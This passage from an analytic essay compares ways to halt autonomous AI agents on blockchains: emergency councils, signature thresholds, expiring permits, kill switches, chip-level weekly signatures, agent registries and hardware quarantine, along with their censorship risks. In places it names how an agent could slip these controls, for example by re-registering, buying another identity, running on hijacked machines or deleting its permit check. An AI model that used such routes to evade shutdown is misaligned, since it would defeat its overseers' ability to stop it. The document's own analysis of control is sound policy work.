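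Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, finds the same tension in a council of eight that needs six signatures to act. If each member has a 10% chance of failing, through absence, corruption or a stolen key, there is a 0.002% chance that at least six fail and force a wrong decision, and a 3.8% chance that at least three fail and leave too few to act.

He warns that real members are not independent, since they can collude or be compromised by the same hack. Their availability is not independent either. A 5% chance that a fault in their shared signing software stops all twelve from signing would lower the chance of gathering nine signatures from 97% to about 93%.

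Two changes make members easier to reach. Michael Lewellen, in guidance published by OpenZeppelin, describes a tool on Optimism that removes members who stop responding and keeps the threshold at 75% of those who remain. OpenZeppelin also suggests giving some seats to organizations and letting any one of up to three employees sign. If three employees are each independently reachable 90% of the time, the seat is reachable 99.9% of the time, but a thief then has three people to target instead of one.

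Even a council that can be reached may be slow. L2BEAT found in July 2026 that the Arbitrum council took at least 24 hours on average to act, because members check the code themselves before signing. The council's four-hour response to the Binance theft that October was unusually quick. Acting quickly is also risky, since an attacker could stage an emergency to rush members into approving something harmful.

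L2BEAT therefore advises networks to let someone other than the council pause the network, and to leave larger decisions to the council. On Optimism, the foundation behind the network can pause it immediately. The pause expires after six months, and the foundation cannot repeat it without the council's approval. The council can also end the pause early and revoke the foundation's power to pause.

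Buterin would go further and let any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two. With twelve members, at least one would almost always be available. But if each had a 10% chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least one could abuse the power would be 72%. Users could accept that risk only because a false alarm would delay their withdrawals without losing them any money.

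### Permission that lapses

An agent with an expiring permit loses its access unless somebody renews it, whereas pauses and councils leave an agent running until somebody acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity but only brief, narrow authority. With a 24-hour permit, an agent can continue for at most a day after people decide to stop it.

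*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a quicker system, which checks a kill switch before each of the agent's actions. The check has to be fast because every action waits for it, and because operators hesitate to use a slow switch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that canceling an agent's permit can also cancel the permits it has passed on to other agents, whether or not the first agent cooperates.

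These methods cut an agent off from services that check its permit. An agent with its own key can still sign payments unless a contract holds its money and also checks the permit.

A signature threshold that suits a council voting to stop an agent can be far too high for renewing one. Suppose nine of twelve members must sign every week to keep a charity agent running, with no second attempt if they fall short. If they succeed 97.4% of the time, the chance that the agent gets through a year without an accidental stop is 0.974⁵², or about 26%. If seven signatures are enough, the chance is 97%. When four members don't bother to sign, a council that needs nine signatures can't stop a harmful agent, and a renewal that needs nine fails even if the agent is harmless.

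In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considered renewal on a much larger scale, in case making people liable for the damage their AI causes proved too weak. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt. He wanted people to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

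The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not exempt an army, target a company they disliked, or stop only one dangerous agent. Withholding a signature would halt Costanza's model and almost every other large model, but would leave Costanza's contract and money where they were.

Any one of the three bodies could stop everything, perhaps by accident. If each published its signature on time in 999 weeks out of 1,000, the chance of a worldwide stoppage within a year would be 14%, unless the chips allowed a grace period. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. It also would not stop a small model spread over television boxes.

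### Registries and suppliers

A business that wants to avoid dangerous agents needs a way to recognize them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for public registries on Ethereum that record an agent's identity, its customers' ratings and independent checks of its work. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the registry contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

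ERC-8004 includes no way to shut an agent down. Under the 2025 draft, each agent gets a "censorship-resistant identifier", and only the agent's own address can change its entry. A registry can only help others decide whether to stop dealing with an agent. An agent with a bad record can register again under a new address. It can also buy somebody else's entry, because each identity is a transferable token (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

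The ratings are also easy to manipulate. *AgentValve* reports that they rarely come with evidence that the customer ever dealt with the agent. If a business trusts agents that score 90 or more, a single top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent over that threshold. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research showing that many entries are placeholders with no active agent. It recommends that an identity also name the agent's operator and the tasks it may perform, which would at least tell people whom to contact.

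Companies that rent out computers have more direct power, because they can halt the model itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Sentry, a hardware design from the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors agents from a separate part of the system. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its permitted boundary. A provider of trusted execution environments could also accept only programs that check for a valid permit before each action, and use attestation to confirm that they do without seeing the agent's data. But such conditions bind only the customers of providers that impose them. Marino and Juels point out that a supplier who sells computing through a smart contract may not know that the buyer is an AI agent.

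| Method | Sense of stopping | Who holds the power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause function | Code halted, often with funds frozen | Whoever the code names | In use, for example on Optimism |
| Payment delay | Single payments frozen for a time | An automatic check, the owner or a vote | In use for routine changes to Arbitrum; spending controls proposed for AI agents |
| Emergency council | Depends on its powers | A fixed number of members | In use on Arbitrum, Optimism and Base |
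| Lapsing permission | Agent cut off from services that check | Whoever renews the permit | Suited to agents under a company's control |
| Weekly signatures for AI chips | Large models halted everywhere | Any one of three international bodies | Proposal only |
| Agent registry | Agent cut off, if others choose to | Each business that consults it | Running, with no power to suspend |
| Conditions set by computing providers | Model halted | The provider | Clouds can close accounts; NVIDIA has a design for automatic quarantine |

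### A switch for agents is also a switch for people

A function that blocks an address works equally well against a rogue agent, a thief and a dissident raising money. Once it exists, people who could never have built it can demand that the keyholders use it. A government can order them to, and a criminal can threaten them. Tornado Cash's developers had made themselves unable to give in to such pressure.

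Restricting the switch to AI agents does not remove the danger. Marino and Juels want special controls to apply only to agents because they expect cryptocurrency users to reject anything broader. But an agent's address can look just like a person's. To enforce the distinction, a network would have to make people prove that they are human. Anyone unwilling, including people who use cryptocurrency to hide from a repressive state, would be subject to the rules for agents.

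People who build harmful agents can also avoid the switch. Someone planning a pyramid scheme can choose a network without a council, keep the money in ether, skip the registry and run the agent on a platform such as Spore.fun. In the worst case, the switch could be used to censor ordinary users while the agents it was meant to stop ran elsewhere.

Defenders of these powers can answer the first part of the objection by limiting the powers. For example, the council of ENS DAO, which governs a naming service for Ethereum addresses, can cancel a malicious proposal if four of its eight members agree, but it cannot spend the treasury. OpenZeppelin considered a similar limit for Arbitrum and advised against it for the time being, because a council that can only veto cannot stop an attack in progress.

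What a broader mandate allows depends on who interprets it. Arbitrum's constitution reserves emergency action for "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability affecting one of the network's chains. The council seized coins stolen from Binance, although that theft did not involve a flaw in Arbitrum. Many people would approve of the seizure, but the next council could interpret the phrase even more broadly.

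Publicity helps users judge a council and elect a better one, although Arbitrum's report comes only after the action. Publicity is also of little use if someone can abolish the council. According to L2BEAT, the team behind Scroll, another layer-2 network, removed the network's Security Council without a vote of the token holders. That council had existed partly to check the team's own changes.

An expiry date on a council's power protects users even if attackers take over the council. ENS DAO recognized that attackers who controlled its whole council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council. So after two years, anyone can remove the council's power without a vote by the members. The drawback is that the power may be gone when an emergency comes.

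Appeals are the least developed of these safeguards. Arbitrum's token holders can dismiss a council member if five sixths of the votes are in favor and enough holders take part, but this punishes the member without compensating the victim. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a "Judicial DAO" to settle disputes over AI agents, but it is so far only a design, and it is part of a system built around Ruan's foundation's token. Even a working court would need a rule about who may represent an agent that has no owner, because the charities the agent supports would have an interest in who is chosen.

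The second part of the objection is harder to answer. Governments and companies could require an agent to have a switch before it can hold dollar tokens or rent from a large cloud company. Avoiding such services costs money, as the Binance thieves found when they sold freezable tokens at a loss. The requirement might persuade a builder who wants customers to include a switch. It would not affect an agent on hijacked machines, and anyone who can edit a copied agent's software can delete the line that checks for a permit.
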